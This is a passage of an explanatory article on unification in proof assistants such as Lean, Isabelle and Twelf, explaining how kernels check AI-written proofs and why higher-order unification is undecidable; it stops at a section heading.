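# Unification in proof assistants and the checking of AI-written proofs and code

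## What a proof assistant checks, and where unification comes in

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (named Coq until 2025) are among the best known. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians use proof assistants to prove theorems, and engineers use them to prove properties of software, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory. This work has historically been slow. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof that the core of the seL4 operating system is correct took about 20 person-years and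 200,000 lines of Isabelle.

Even at that length, a formal proof as written leaves out most of the detail. A complete proof would name every object that each lemma applies to, along with its type, which would be tedious to write out. The system reconstructs the missing parts largely by unification, which means finding values for the unknowns in two expressions that make the expressions equal.

AI systems now write such proofs faster than anyone can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results in 722 papers, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45% of them with Lean code. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that would fill more than 250,000 pages, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s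 Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Confidence in a proof that long has to rest on the software that checked it. Days after that release, Anthropic and OpenAI each posted a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, with a formal version attached. The two releases were about four hours apart, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

### From a script to a theorem

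Suppose someone asks a language model to prove, in Lean, that if a = b and b = c then a = c, for natural numbers a, b and c. The model might write this:

```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a = b) (h2 : b = c) : a = c :=
  Eq.trans h1 h2
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement, in which `h1` and `h2` name the two assumptions. The second line is the proof, which applies a library lemma, `Eq.trans`, to both assumptions. For any type and any three objects x, y and z of that type, the lemma turns a proof of x = y and a proof of y = z into a proof of x = z. So it needs six inputs (the type, the three objects and the two proofs), and the model supplied only the two proofs.

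The elaborator, the part of Lean that turns what the author typed into a complete formal term, supplies the other four. It starts by putting an unknown in each gap:

Eq.trans ?T ?x ?y ?z h1 h2

The lemma's conclusion is now ?x = ?z, and the goal is a = c. The two match only if ?x is a, ?z is c and ?T is the natural numbers. The assumption `h1` proves a = b where the lemma expects a = ?y, so ?y is b. The last input, `h2`, then fits with no variables left to fill in.

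The elaborator passes the finished term to the kernel, which decides what counts as a theorem. The kernel works out from scratch what the term proves, compares the result with the statement, and accepts or rejects the term.

If the model had written the assumptions in the wrong order, `Eq.trans h2 h1`, the process would have stopped earlier. The lemma's first argument must be a proof of a = ?y, but h2 is a proof of b = c, and no choice of ?y turns b into a. (The letters a, b and c stand for arbitrary fixed numbers, so a unifier that set b equal to a would be proving a weaker theorem.) Lean reports the mismatch, and the model can read the message and try again. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes four days of this loop, in which Anthropic's Claude Code wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq proving one stage of a compiler correct. Claude Code compiled each attempt,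 diagnosed the errors and revised, sometimes for hours unattended. The person in charge gave hints in English when it got stuck and wrote no proof code.

An unfinished proof can also get past the elaborator. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for proofs that the author means to finish later, and as Abramov (2025) explains in *The Math Is Haunted*, it closes any goal. The kernel accepts the result because `sorry` enters the term as an extra axiom. Lean prints a warning, and a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem will show whether it depends on `sorry`. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran that command on the proof's five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

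### Terms, types and equality by computation

The finished proof in the example is a lambda term. Lambda terms are a notation for functions. Apart from variables and named constants, every lambda term is either an abstraction or an application. An abstraction, λx. t, is the function that takes an input x and returns t, so λx. x + 1 adds one to its input. (Lean writes `fun` for λ.) An application, f a, applies the function f to the input a. The proof of `chain` is a function that takes three numbers and proofs of the two assumptions, and returns a proof that a = c.

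Every term has a type, which records what sort of thing it is. The term λx. x + 1 has type Nat → Nat, the type of functions from natural numbers to natural numbers, so a type checker rejects an attempt to apply it to the truth value "true". In Lean, statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is a term of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has that type.

A type checker must constantly determine whether two terms are equal, and it relies heavily on two rules to do so. One is the beta rule, which computes an application by substitution: (λx. t) a becomes t with a in place of x. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, gives the example of (λx. λy. y + x) 0, which becomes λy. y + 0. If the argument were a term containing a different y instead of 0, the checker would have to rename the inner y before substituting, to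 keep the two distinct.

The eta rule makes λx. f x equal to f, provided x does not occur in f. For instance, the function that takes n and returns the successor of n is equal to the successor function. Without this rule, the two would count as different terms even though they return the same result on every input.

In the simply typed case, where types are built only from basic types and arrows and the only computation is by these rules, this kind of equality is routine to check. Beta steps always end, and their order does not affect the final result. To compare two terms, a program applies beta steps to both until none remain, applies eta, and checks whether the results are the same apart from the names of bound variables. This procedure always finishes, although it can take an extremely long time on contrived terms.

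Lean allows more, because its definitional equality, which the type checker establishes by computing and without a proof, also unfolds definitions. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so y + 0 computes to y and the checker treats the two as the same. The equation 0 + y = y is also true, but 0 + y doesn't compute any further when y is unknown, so the author has to prove the equation by induction. Whether an equation needs a proof depends on whether the checker can establish it by computing, which has little to do with how obvious it is to a person.

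### Solving for the unknowns

The ?x and ?y in the example are metavariables, unknowns in a proof or statement that the system must fill in. A substitution assigns terms to metavariables, and applying it replaces every occurrence of those metavariables with their assigned terms, all at once. A unifier of two expressions is a substitution that makes them equal.

The simplest setting is first-order unification, where unknowns stand for objects and never for functions, and where "equal" means identical symbol for symbol. Take the equation

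f(1, y) = f(x, 2)

with x and y unknown. Both sides begin with f and have two inputs, so the equation holds exactly when the inputs agree pair by pair: 1 = x and y = 2. Each of these is already an answer. The unifier sets x to 1 and y to 2, both sides become f(1, 2), and no other assignment works.

Often there are many unifiers. The equation f(x) = f(y) holds whenever x and y are the same term, such as 1, 2 or g(7). Setting x to y and leaving y open covers all of these cases. This is the most general unifier, because every other unifier is a special case of it. There may also be no unifier. The equation f(1) = g(1) fails because the outermost symbols differ. The equation x = f(x) fails because x would have to contain itself, which the occurs check detects.

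In 1965, J. Alan Robinson published an algorithm that solves every first-order unification problem. It always stops, and it either returns a most general unifier or reports that no unifier exists. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) note in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that the most general unifier is unique up to the names of the variables left open. A proof assistant can adopt it without ruling out any other solution, so if the proof later fails, the system never has to go back and try a different unifier.

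A system can also put off a decision by leaving an unknown open. Paulson and colleagues give the example of a rule that if c belongs to A × B (pairs with a first component in A and a second in B), then the first component of c belongs to A. Someone who wants to prove the conclusion can use the rule backwards, and must then prove that c belongs to A × ?B, where ?B is still unknown. If c turns out to be the pair (3, true), unification later sets ?B to the type of truth values, so the person doesn't have to guess it in advance.

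Isabelle's first project was a proof assistant for a type theory whose terms included lambda abstractions, which first-order unification does not handle. It needed higher-order unification, in which unknowns may stand for functions and equality includes the beta rule. Unlike first-order unification, higher-order unification does not guarantee a single best answer.

### Two designs for trust

A modern proof assistant is a large piece of software and certainly contains bugs. To prevent most of these bugs from undermining accepted proofs, its designers try to keep the trusted base small. The trusted base is all the software that must be correct for an accepted proof to count. There are two common ways to keep it small.

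Robin Milner devised one of them in the 1970s for Edinburgh LCF, a system for reasoning about programs. He wrote it in ML, a programming language he created for the purpose. ML has abstract types, which are kinds of data that the rest of a program can handle only through a fixed list of functions. Milner made "theorem" an abstract type whose functions were the inference rules of the logic. One rule, for example, takes a theorem of the form "for all x, φ(x)" and a term a, and returns the theorem φ(a). It raises an error if given anything of the wrong form. No other code can make a theorem, so every value of that type must have come from the rules.

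Proof search then happens outside the kernel. In LCF, a tactic is a function that takes a goal and returns simpler goals, along with a procedure for building the desired theorem once those goals are proved. If the tactic is badly written, this procedure may fail or build the wrong theorem, but it cannot build a false one, because it can only use the kernel's functions. According to Paulson and colleagues, Milner chose this design partly because he kept running out of memory. A system built this way can discard each proof as soon as it has the theorem.

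The other design keeps the proof. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from 1967. The assistant must produce a proof term, which is a complete record of the proof in a small formal language, and a separate small program checks it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the central step, in which the checker computes the type of the proof term and tests whether that type is definitionally equal to the statement the author claims to have proved. The check is the same whether a person, an elaborate search program or a language model produced the term.

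A stored proof term also lets outsiders check the proof. Lean can export its proofs to a file, and the language of that file is small enough for an outsider to write a checker from scratch, though according to the guide this is "not an afternoon project". Within hours of the release of the Riemann hypothesis proof, Sutherland ran the full export through nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, which accepted it in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists Lean's official kernel and several more checkers, written in different programming languages, that also accepted it. A fault that let a false proof through would have to be present in all of them. An LCF-style system that has discarded its proofs has no comparable file to export, so a doubter's main recourse is to run the original script again. The drawback of the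 de Bruijn design is the storage it needs, which is considerable for 17 million lines of Lean.

Neither arrangement determines whether unification happens inside the kernel. Isabelle follows LCF and has higher-order unification in its kernel, whereas Lean's elaborator does its unification before passing the term to the kernel.

### What it would mean for unification to certify a proof

The question "Can unification certify an AI-written proof?" can mean three different things, and the value b that the elaborator found for ?y in `chain` is enough to distinguish them.

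"Certify" might mean only that unification finds the missing parts. Without b, the term is incomplete and a kernel has nothing to check. If the search fails or stops early, the system rejects the script, even though its idea may be sound. This is a loss of completeness and annoys the author, but it does not produce a false theorem.

It might mean that the system records the theorem because the unifier succeeded, without checking b again. A bug in the unifier could then make the system accept a false theorem, so the unifier would be part of the trusted base, the code on which the soundness of the whole system depends.

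Or it might mean that something else checks the unifier's answer. The kernel takes the term with b already filled in, computes the statement that the term proves, and compares that statement with a = c. This check doesn't depend on how the unifier chose b.

Finding a unifier and checking one are different tasks. Checking means substituting the values and comparing the two sides, which in the simply typed case always ends in a yes or a no. When the unknowns may be functions, no program can always find a unifier or report that none exists. But an author can supply the values instead of leaving them to the unification algorithm. If a model writes out all six inputs, as in `@Eq.trans Nat a b c h1 h2`, the algorithm has almost nothing left to find, and the kernel's check is the same as when the algorithm fills them in.

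## Why higher-order unification is undecidable and has many answers

In the proof of `chain`, only one choice of values fitted. Proofs by induction lead to harder equations, because the unknown is a property instead of an object. To prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, an author applies the principle that if ?P holds of 0, and if ?P n always implies ?P (n + 1), then ?P n holds for every n. The system must work out ?P from the equation

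?P n = (0 + n = n)

where n is arbitrary. Here ?P stands for a function that takes a number and returns a statement, and the answer is λn. 0 + n = n. Spies and Forster (2020), in *Undecidability of Higher-Order Unification Formalised in Coq*, give this example along with a less obvious relative. Some induction principles start at 1 and conclude ?P (n + 1). Such a principle still proves 0 + n = n if ?P is λm. 0 + pred m = pred m, where pred subtracts one, but the two sides agree only once the system has computed pred (n + 1) to n.

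### The exact problem

An instance of higher-order unification is a pair of simply typed terms, s and t, of the same type. Either may contain metavariables, which can have any type, including function types. A unifier is a substitution that replaces each metavariable with a term of the same type and makes s and t equal up to the beta and eta rules. The decision problem is to determine whether a given pair has a unifier.

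In *Higher-Order Unification and Matching*, Dowek compares higher-order unification to solving equations up to associativity. No substitution for X makes X + d identical, symbol for symbol, to b + (c + d). But X = b + c is a solution if the solver treats sums that differ only in bracketing as equal. Higher-order unification similarly treats terms as equal if the beta and eta rules can convert one into the other.

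The value of an unknown may contain new variables, but it can't refer to variables bound inside the equation. So λx. ?Y = λx. x has no solution. (Setting ?Y to x would refer to some other x, and substitution renames the bound one to keep them apart.) For its value to depend on x, the unknown has to receive x as an input, as in λx. ?Y x = λx. x, which the identity function solves. This scope rule also lets an author pack several equations into one. The equations s₁ = t₁ and s₂ = t₂ together have the same unifiers as

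λh. h s₁ s₂ = λh. h t₁ t₂

since no substitution can replace the bound variable h.

### Four answers, or infinitely many

Let a be a constant, let g be a constant function with two inputs, and consider

?F a = g a a

The equation ?F a = g a a has exactly four solutions: λx. g x x, λx. g x a, λx. g a x and λx. g a a. Any solution can be written as λx. t, with t fully computed. Replacing x with the constant a can't trigger further beta steps, so t must already be g a a, except that x may replace either or both occurrences of a. None of the four solutions is more general than another, because none contains an unknown that a further substitution could fill in.

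The same choice comes up whenever someone replaces a term with an equal one. If g is addition and a = b, rewriting a + a using this equation could give b + b, b + a, a + b, or (if nothing changes) a + a, depending on which occurrences of a the author means to replace. With ten occurrences, there would be 1,024 possibilities.

When no single unifier covers all the others, a procedure can at best return a complete set of unifiers, meaning a set such that every unifier is a special case of some member. A most general unifier is a complete set with one member. Here the smallest complete set has four. Vukmirović, Bentkamp and Nummelin (2021), in *Efficient Full Higher-Order Unification*, found that the definition of a complete set is easy to get wrong. The equation ?F a c = ?F b c has a most general unifier, λx y. ?G y, where ?G is a new unknown. This unifier covers every function that ignores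 its first input. Under a definition from 1976, it did not count as most general, because another unifier might give ?G a conflicting value. Vukmirović and colleagues had repeated the flawed definition in an earlier version of their paper.

A complete set can also be infinite. Let f be a constant function with one input, and take

?X (f a) = f (?X a)

The identity function is a solution, since it makes both sides f a. So is λx. f x, which makes both sides f (f a). In general, if ?X applies f to its input n times, both sides become f applied n + 1 times to a. Every n gives a solution, there are no others, and again no solution is a special case of another.

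### Huet's search

In 1975 Gérard Huet published the procedure that most later systems build on. It relies on every fully computed term having the form λx₁ … xₙ. h t₁ … tₘ, where the head h is a single symbol. A term is flexible if its head is a metavariable, which a substitution can change, and rigid if its head is a constant or a bound variable, which no substitution can change.

The procedure keeps a list of equations still to solve and the substitution built so far. If both sides of an equation are rigid, it simplifies the equation by comparing their heads. If the heads differ, this line of search fails. If they are the same, the procedure replaces the equation with one equation for each pair of corresponding inputs, as in the first-order case.

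The search branches when one side is flexible and the other rigid, as in ?F a = g a a. Whatever ?F is, ?F a must compute to a term with head g. That head can come from ?F itself or from one of the inputs to ?F. Imitation covers the possibility that ?F supplies the g. It sets

?F := λx. g (?F₁ x) (?F₂ x)

and leaves both inputs of g as new unknowns that may depend on x. Projection covers the possibility that the g comes from an input, and sets ?F := λx. x. (If the input is itself a function, projection applies it to new unknowns.)

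On this example, projection turns the equation into a = g a a. The heads a and g differ, so the branch fails. Imitation turns it into g (?F₁ a) (?F₂ a) = g a a, which simplifies to

?F₁ a = a and ?F₂ a = a

Each of these equations is again flexible on one side and rigid on the other. Imitation solves ?F₁ a = a with the constant function λx. a, and projection solves it with λx. x. The same two solutions work for ?F₂, so there are four successful branches.

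| ?F₁ | ?F₂ | resulting ?F |
|---|---|---|
| λx. x | λx. x | λx. g x x |
| λx. x | λx. a | λx. g x a |
| λx. a | λx. x | λx. g a x |
| λx. a | λx. a | λx. g a a |

The other equation, ?X (f a) = f (?X a), has infinitely many solutions. Projection gives one immediately, with both sides equal to f a. Imitation sets ?X := λx. f (?X₁ x), which reduces the equation to ?X₁ (f a) = f (?X₁ a), the original with a new variable name. Projection therefore gives another solution at every level of the search, and the levels never end. A program that always tried imitation first would run forever without finding any of these solutions, so an implementation has to explore every branch eventually.

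An equation whose sides are both flexible, such as ?F a = ?G b, is called a flex-flex pair, and it has no rigid head to guide the search. Vukmirović and colleagues note that even ?F ?X = ?G a has infinitely many unifiers, none of which is a special case of another. But a flex-flex pair always has at least one easy solution, in which both functions ignore their inputs and return the same new variable z. With one new variable for each basic type, this solves any number of flex-flex pairs at once. Huet's procedure therefore postpones these pairs. When only flex-flex pairs remain, it stops, reports that a unifier exists, and returns the remaining pairs as conditions on the answer. Isabelle and several automatic provers use this approach.

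The easy solution requires introducing a new variable z. Spies and Forster give the example λx y. ?F x = λx y. ?F y, where ?F takes and returns objects of some type α. The equation holds if ?F always returns z. If values could not contain new variables and α had no closed terms, every permitted value of ?F would equal the identity function, and the equation would fail. A solver would therefore first have to find out whether α has any closed terms. In a system like Lean, where statements are types, that would mean finding out whether an arbitrary statement is provable.

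### Finding every unifier

Some newer methods of automatic proof need all the unifiers, including those of flex-flex pairs. D. C. Jensen and Tomasz Pietrzykowski published a procedure for this in 1976. It finds a place where the two terms disagree, then branches over possible values for the unknowns at that place or above it. One of its rules, iteration, tries values in which an unknown function uses one of its inputs somewhere inside its body. The input can appear beneath any number of extra bound variables of any types, so a single step has infinitely many branches.

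The procedure also wastes effort on easy problems. It never stops on ?G = f ?G, which the first-order occurs check rejects immediately. Imitation turns the equation into f ?G′ = f (f ?G′), and each further imitation adds one more f to each side. When the disagreement lies under a hundred matching symbols, the procedure goes through all hundred again after every substitution.

Vukmirović and colleagues first presented a procedure in 2020 that also finds a complete set of solutions, with much less searching. It splits equations into smaller ones as Huet's does, so it never revisits a part that already matches. It uses Huet's rules whenever one side is rigid and uses iteration only for flex-flex pairs. Before branching, it checks whether a faster specialised algorithm can solve the equation. These exist for first-order terms and for higher-order patterns, where every unknown function is applied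 only to distinct bound variables. On the equation ?F a = a, the procedure finds both solutions (the identity function and the function that always returns a) and stops.

For ?F a = ?G b, the procedure can assume that the two functions share a common part, ?H:

?F := λx. ?H x (?F′ x) and ?G := λy. ?H (?G′ y) y

The equation becomes ?H a (?F′ a) = ?H (?G′ b) b. Comparing the inputs to ?H gives a = ?G′ b and ?F′ a = b. Imitation solves both with constant functions, so ?F = λx. ?H x b and ?G = λy. ?H a y. Both sides are then ?H a b, whatever ?H is, so this one unifier covers infinitely many others. In tests with Zipperposition, an automatic theorem prover, the new procedure clearly outperformed the older one. It still can't finish when the complete set of unifiers is infinite, as with ?X (f a) = f (?X a).

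### Why no program can decide the problem

A problem is undecidable if no program can correctly answer yes or no to every instance in finite time. The usual way to prove this is by reduction, which means translating a problem already known to be undecidable into the new one, so that a program for the new problem would also solve the old one.

Whether unification is decidable depends on the order of the unknowns. Objects have order one. Functions from objects to objects have order two, and functions that take such functions as inputs have order three. Robinson's algorithm decides the first-order case. In 1972 Huet and Claudio Lucchesi independently proved that third-order unification is undecidable, and Goldfarb's *The undecidability of the second-order unification problem* (1981) extended this result to order two.

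Huet's reduction starts from a puzzle called the Post correspondence problem. There are several kinds of card, each with one string on the top half and another on the bottom, and an unlimited supply of every kind. The aim is a row of cards in which the top halves spell the same string as the bottom halves. Spies and Forster simplify the proof by using a version in which the row must begin with a particular card. Suppose that card has 1 on top and 10 below, and another has 01 on top and 1 below. In that order, they spell 101 on both halves. No program can determine, for every set of cards, whether such a row exists.

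To turn the puzzle into unification, let u₀ and u₁ be functions that stand for the symbols 0 and 1, so that the string 10 becomes λz. u₁ (u₀ z). Joining strings then amounts to applying one after another. Write T₀ and T₁ for the top strings of the two cards, and B₀ and B₁ for the bottom strings. The puzzle becomes

λu₀ u₁. T₀ (?R T₀ T₁) = λu₀ u₁. B₀ (?R B₀ B₁)

The unknown ?R describes the rest of the row. The scope rule keeps u₀ and u₁ out of ?R, so ?R can't add symbols and can only arrange the strings it receives. The same ?R occurs on both sides, so the top and bottom must use the same cards. In the example, ?R := λp q. q z uses the second card once, and both sides spell 101. This is a third-order problem because ?R takes functions as inputs.

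Goldfarb's reduction starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to determine whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this. Any such equation can be rewritten as a system of equations over the natural numbers, each of the form x = 1, x + y = z or x · y = z. So it's enough to express these three forms as unification problems.

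A simpler version of the argument, due to Dowek, shows the idea. It represents the number n by the function λa f. f (… (f a)), which applies f to a n times. The unknowns must be limited to functions of this kind, and one equation for each unknown does that:

λa f. f (?x a f) = λa f. ?x (f a) f

This is ?X (f a) = f (?X a) again, except that a and f are now bound and ?x receives them as inputs. As before, the solutions are exactly the functions that apply f some number of times. Addition applies f as many times as y says and then as many times as x says:

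λa f. ?x (?y a f) f

Multiplication repeats "apply f y times" x times:

λa f. ?x a (λb. ?y b f)

The system u = 1, u + u = v and x · x = v requires x² = 2, which no natural number satisfies, so the corresponding unification problem has no unifier. Replacing x · x = v with the two equations v + v = w and x · x = w gives x² = 4, and the unifier sets ?x to λa f. f (f a). A program that could decide every unification problem would therefore decide Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible.

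This version needs unknowns that take the function f as an input. Goldfarb could use only unknowns that take objects. He fixed one step function S for the whole problem and represented n as "apply S n times". Addition still works, by applying one number after another. Multiplication doesn't, because it relied on replacing f with a different step. Goldfarb instead added an unknown that holds a table of the calculation. To multiply 3 by 2, the table lists the running total and the number of steps so far:

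(0, 0), (2, 1), (4, 2)

Adding the claimed result, (6, 3), to the end of the original table gives the same list as adding 2 to the total and 1 to the count in every original row, then putting (0, 0) at the front. The two lists would differ if the claimed product were anything other than 6, so an equation between them holds only if the product is right. Spies and Forster express this as a single unification equation, where Goldfarb used two. The unifier contains the whole multiplication, row by row, so it is easy to check even when it is hard to find.

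Restricting the number of unknowns doesn't restore decidability. Farmer (1991), in *Simple Second-Order Languages for which Unification is Undecidable*, proved that some fixed number of function unknowns and one constant with two inputs are enough to make second-order unification undecidable. Cerna and Parsert, in *One is all you need*, proved that it remains undecidable with a single function unknown, no unknown objects, one two-input constant and two constants with no inputs, which is only one constant more than ?F a = g a a contains. Second-order unification is decidable, however, if every constant has at most one input, as Farmer showed in 1988.

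Decidability can also depend on small details in the definition of equality. Matching is unification where only one side contains unknowns, as in ?F a = g a a. Ralph Loader proved in 2003 that higher-order matching is undecidable if equality includes only the beta rule. Colin Stirling showed that it is decidable if equality also includes eta. Dudenhefner (2026), in *Mechanized Undecidability of Higher-order beta-Matching (Extended Version)*, explains why the undecidability proof fails with eta. To exclude unintended solutions, the proof limits how many λs a solution can contain, but eta allows extra λs that cancel out later.

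### Machine-checked versions

Spies and Forster used the proof assistant Coq to prove the Huet, Goldfarb and Dowek results, which limit proof assistants' own methods. This took about 7,300 lines, plus 2,400 lines of general library material. Goldfarb's theorem took about 1,000 of the 7,300 lines, a quarter of them for multiplication, and the simplified version of Huet's took 400. They report that Coq kept them from making small errors, particularly in the multiplication argument.

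Spies and Forster proved that a decider for unification would yield a decider for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. They couldn't prove directly in Coq that unification has no decider, because Coq's logic is compatible with an added axiom that every problem has one. They used only the beta rule, so the checked theorems concern a slightly different problem from the one defined above. Dowek's chapter, which they followed for the simplest of the three proofs, defines the problem with both rules.

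Dudenhefner has since added a Rocq proof for matching with beta alone. Loader's original argument was too intricate to formalise easily, so Dudenhefner replaced it with a reduction from a puzzle about rewriting strings. Each rule replaces two neighbouring symbols with two others, and the question is whether some row of 0s can become a row of 1s. With the rules 00 → 22, 02 → 11 and 20 → 11, four 0s are enough:

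0000 → 0220 → 1120 → 1111

Shorter rows never get there. In general no program can tell whether any length will work.

### What a search can still do

No program can answer every higher-order unification problem, but a program can eventually find a unifier whenever one exists. The crudest such program lists every possible substitution, applies each to both sides, computes the results and compares them. Spies and Forster also verified in Coq that unifiers can be found this way. Huet's procedure gives the same guarantee with far less computation, and Huch (2020) notes in *Higher Order Unification* that practical algorithms succeed in many cases despite undecidability.

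If there is no unifier, the search may never end. Changing one letter of the earlier example is enough to cause this:

?X (f a) = f (?X b)

Projection gives f a = f b, which fails because a and b are different constants. Imitation gives the same equation with a new unknown. Every level of the search therefore has one branch that fails and one that continues. A person can see that this pattern repeats forever. Farmer's 1988 algorithm also covers this equation, since none of its constants takes more than one input. But no program can detect every case in which the search continues forever without finding a solution.

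A time limit doesn't solve the problem either. If a program could compute a long enough limit for each equation, we could decide unification by searching up to that limit and answering no if we found nothing. Unification is undecidable, so no such program exists, and any limit that a system sets in practice will sometimes cut off a search that would have succeeded. Isabelle sets a limit, while Twelf doesn't need one because it solves only higher-order patterns and postpones everything else.

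### Checking a unifier

Checking a proposed unifier involves no search. For ?F := λx. g x a, the left side of the first example becomes (λx. g x a) a, which reduces to g a a, the same as the right side.

The types guarantee that the computation finishes. Without them, a term such as (λx. x x) (λx. x x), which turns into itself after one beta step, would keep reducing forever. Types exclude this term because x would have to be a function that accepts itself as input, so its type would have to contain itself. Dowek traces the same problem to Russell's paradox. In naive set theory, let R be the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. Unfolding the definition of R turns the statement "R is a member of R" into its own negation, and then into the negation of that. Types prevent anyone from writing this statement.

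A guarantee that a computation will finish puts no useful limit on the time or memory it needs. Let twice be λf x. f (f x), which applies a function f two times. Then twice twice f applies f four times, and twice twice twice f applies it 16 times. With four copies of twice the number is 65,536. With five it is 2 to the power 65,536, which has 19,729 digits, so no computer could write out all the applications of f. The simple type system allows all of these terms because each copy of twice can have a different type.

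A program can often compare two terms without computing them fully. For instance, it can stop as soon as it finds that they have different rigid heads, because such terms can't be equal. But Richard Statman proved in 1979 that no method is fast on all simply typed terms. If the time limit is a stack of any fixed number of exponentials, 2 to the power 2 and so on up to the size of the terms, every method will exceed it on some comparisons. Terms from ordinary proofs rarely take anywhere near this long. Lean's definitional equality goes beyond the simply typed case and is undecidable, so no method can always give a correct yes-or-no answer.

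Checking needs no search, so a component that nobody has to trust can do the searching, whether it uses Huet's procedure, a rule of thumb or a language model's guesses. Undecidability can then cause the system to miss a valid proof, but it does not cause the trusted part to accept an invalid one.

A unifier is evidence that an equation has a solution, and anyone can check it. Unsolvable equations don't all have evidence that a program can check. If they did, a program could decide whether any equation has a solution by alternately testing possible unifiers and possible pieces of evidence until one passed, but higher-order unification is undecidable. So when a proof assistant reports that it couldn't unify two terms, the message often means only that its method found no unifier.

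Checking also doesn't determine which of several unifiers the author meant. All four values of ?F pass the check for ?F a = g a a, but the rest of the proof may work with only one of them. For example, when g is addition, an author who wants to rewrite a + a as b + a needs λx. g x a. If the system picks λx. g x x, it gets b + b, and the next step may fail even though the author's reasoning was correct. The system then has to try another unifier, or the author has to supply the right one.

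## Twelf: unification restricted to problems with one answer

Twelf solves only equations that have a single best answer and postpones the rest, so it never has to choose between unifiers. Frank Pfenning and Carsten Schürmann released it in the late 1990s as a tool for reasoning about logics and programming languages. It implements LF (the Edinburgh Logical Framework), a small typed language for defining logics and writing proofs in them.

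### Proofs as LF terms

An author starts by declaring the statements and rules of the logic. For implication, the declarations could be:

```
prop  : type.
proof : prop -> type.
=>    : prop -> prop -> prop.
intro : (proof A -> proof B) -> proof (A => B).
elim  : proof (A => B) -> proof A -> proof B.
```

The first line introduces a type of statements. The second gives each statement A its own type, `proof A`, whose terms are the proofs of A. `proof A` is a dependent type, meaning a type that depends on a term. The third line declares `=>`, which combines two statements into one (a further declaration lets authors write it between them). The last two lines are inference rules. `intro` turns a function from proofs of A to proofs of B into a proof of A => B. `elim` takes a proof of A => B and a proof of A and returns a proof of B.

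A proof of A => A is then `intro (λp. p)`, since λp. p turns any proof of A into a proof of A. As in Lean, checking it means computing its type and comparing that with `proof (A => A)`. The comparison always finishes because LF's equality consists of only the beta and eta rules and its definitions are non-recursive abbreviations, whereas finishing isn't guaranteed in Lean.

The declarations are axioms, and no type checker can determine whether they are sensible. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) points out that someone could declare a constant `invalid` of type `proof A`, which would then count as a proof of every statement. Anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted source must therefore choose the declarations and the statement themselves, and accept only the proof term from the source.

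LF represents a quantifier as an operation on functions. If A is a function from individuals to statements, `forall A` is the statement that A x holds for every x. Its two rules are:

```
all_i : ({x:i} proof (A x)) -> proof (forall A).
all_e : proof (forall A) -> {T:i} proof (A T).
```

Here `i` is the type of individuals, and `{x:i}` means "for every x of type i". The second rule takes a proof of `forall A` and an individual T, and returns a proof of A T. Neither rule declares A, so Twelf treats it as an implicit input. Authors leave it out and Twelf solves for it, much as Lean did in `chain`. Solving for A takes higher-order unification because A is a function.

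### Equations that can be read backwards

In 1991 Dale Miller identified a class of higher-order equations that are as well behaved as first-order ones. In a higher-order pattern, the inputs of every unknown function are distinct bound variables. An example is

?F x y = g y

where x and y are bound variables and g is a constant. The equation already states what ?F returns when its inputs are x and y, so the solver can read it as a definition and set ?F := λx y. g y.

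No other value works. Suppose ?F is λu v. t. Applying it to x and y replaces u with x and v with y in t, and the result must be g y. By the scope rule, t can't contain x or y, so the y in the result must have come from v. Hence t is g v. This step is called inversion. Applying ?F renames u and v to x and y, and because x and y are distinct, the solver can undo the renaming.

The right side may contain a variable that the unknown function doesn't receive. The equation ?F x = g y has no solution, because ?F has no way to produce y. But ?F x = g (?G x y) has one if ?G doesn't use its second input. The solver sets ?G := λx y. ?H x, where ?H is a new unknown, and then ?F := λx. g (?H x). This step, called pruning, loses no solutions, because any ?G that used y would make the equation false. When the same unknown is applied on both sides, as in ?F x y = ?F y x, ?F can use neither input. The equation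 ?F x = g (?F x) fails the occurs check.

For patterns, the solver never has to branch. It splits equations between rigid terms as Huet's procedure does and solves the others by inversion and pruning. It either finds a most general unifier or correctly reports that none exists.

An example from Pientka (2012), in *An insider’s look at LF type reconstruction*, shows how patterns come up in ordinary work. An author wants to describe how to turn a proof of (∀x. A(x)) ∧ B into a proof of ∀x. (A(x) ∧ B). The new proof uses the rule for "and" inside the scope of a bound variable a. The author omits the two statements that this rule joins, and since either might mention a, Twelf represents them as ?X a and ?Y a. The first proof supplied to the rule proves A a and the second proves B, which gives

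?X a = A a and ?Y a = B

Inversion sets ?X to A and ?Y to the function that ignores its input and returns B. So unification shows that only the first statement depends on a.

An equation can have more than one solution when an input repeats. For example, ?F x x = g x has two solutions, λu v. g u and λu v. g v, because the x on the right could have come from either input. The same can happen when an input is a constant, and ?F a = g a a has four solutions. If the input is another unknown, as in ?F ?X = a, then ?F could ignore its input and return a, or it could return its input, with ?X set to a.

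Some equations outside the class also have a unique solution. One example is ?F (h x) = h x, where x is bound and h is a constant. Because x is out of scope for ?F, the only solution is the function that returns its input. Twelf doesn't solve this equation immediately, because the input h x is not a variable. Twelf checks only the form of the inputs, which is quick, but it sets aside some equations that a more powerful solver could handle.

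### Postponed equations

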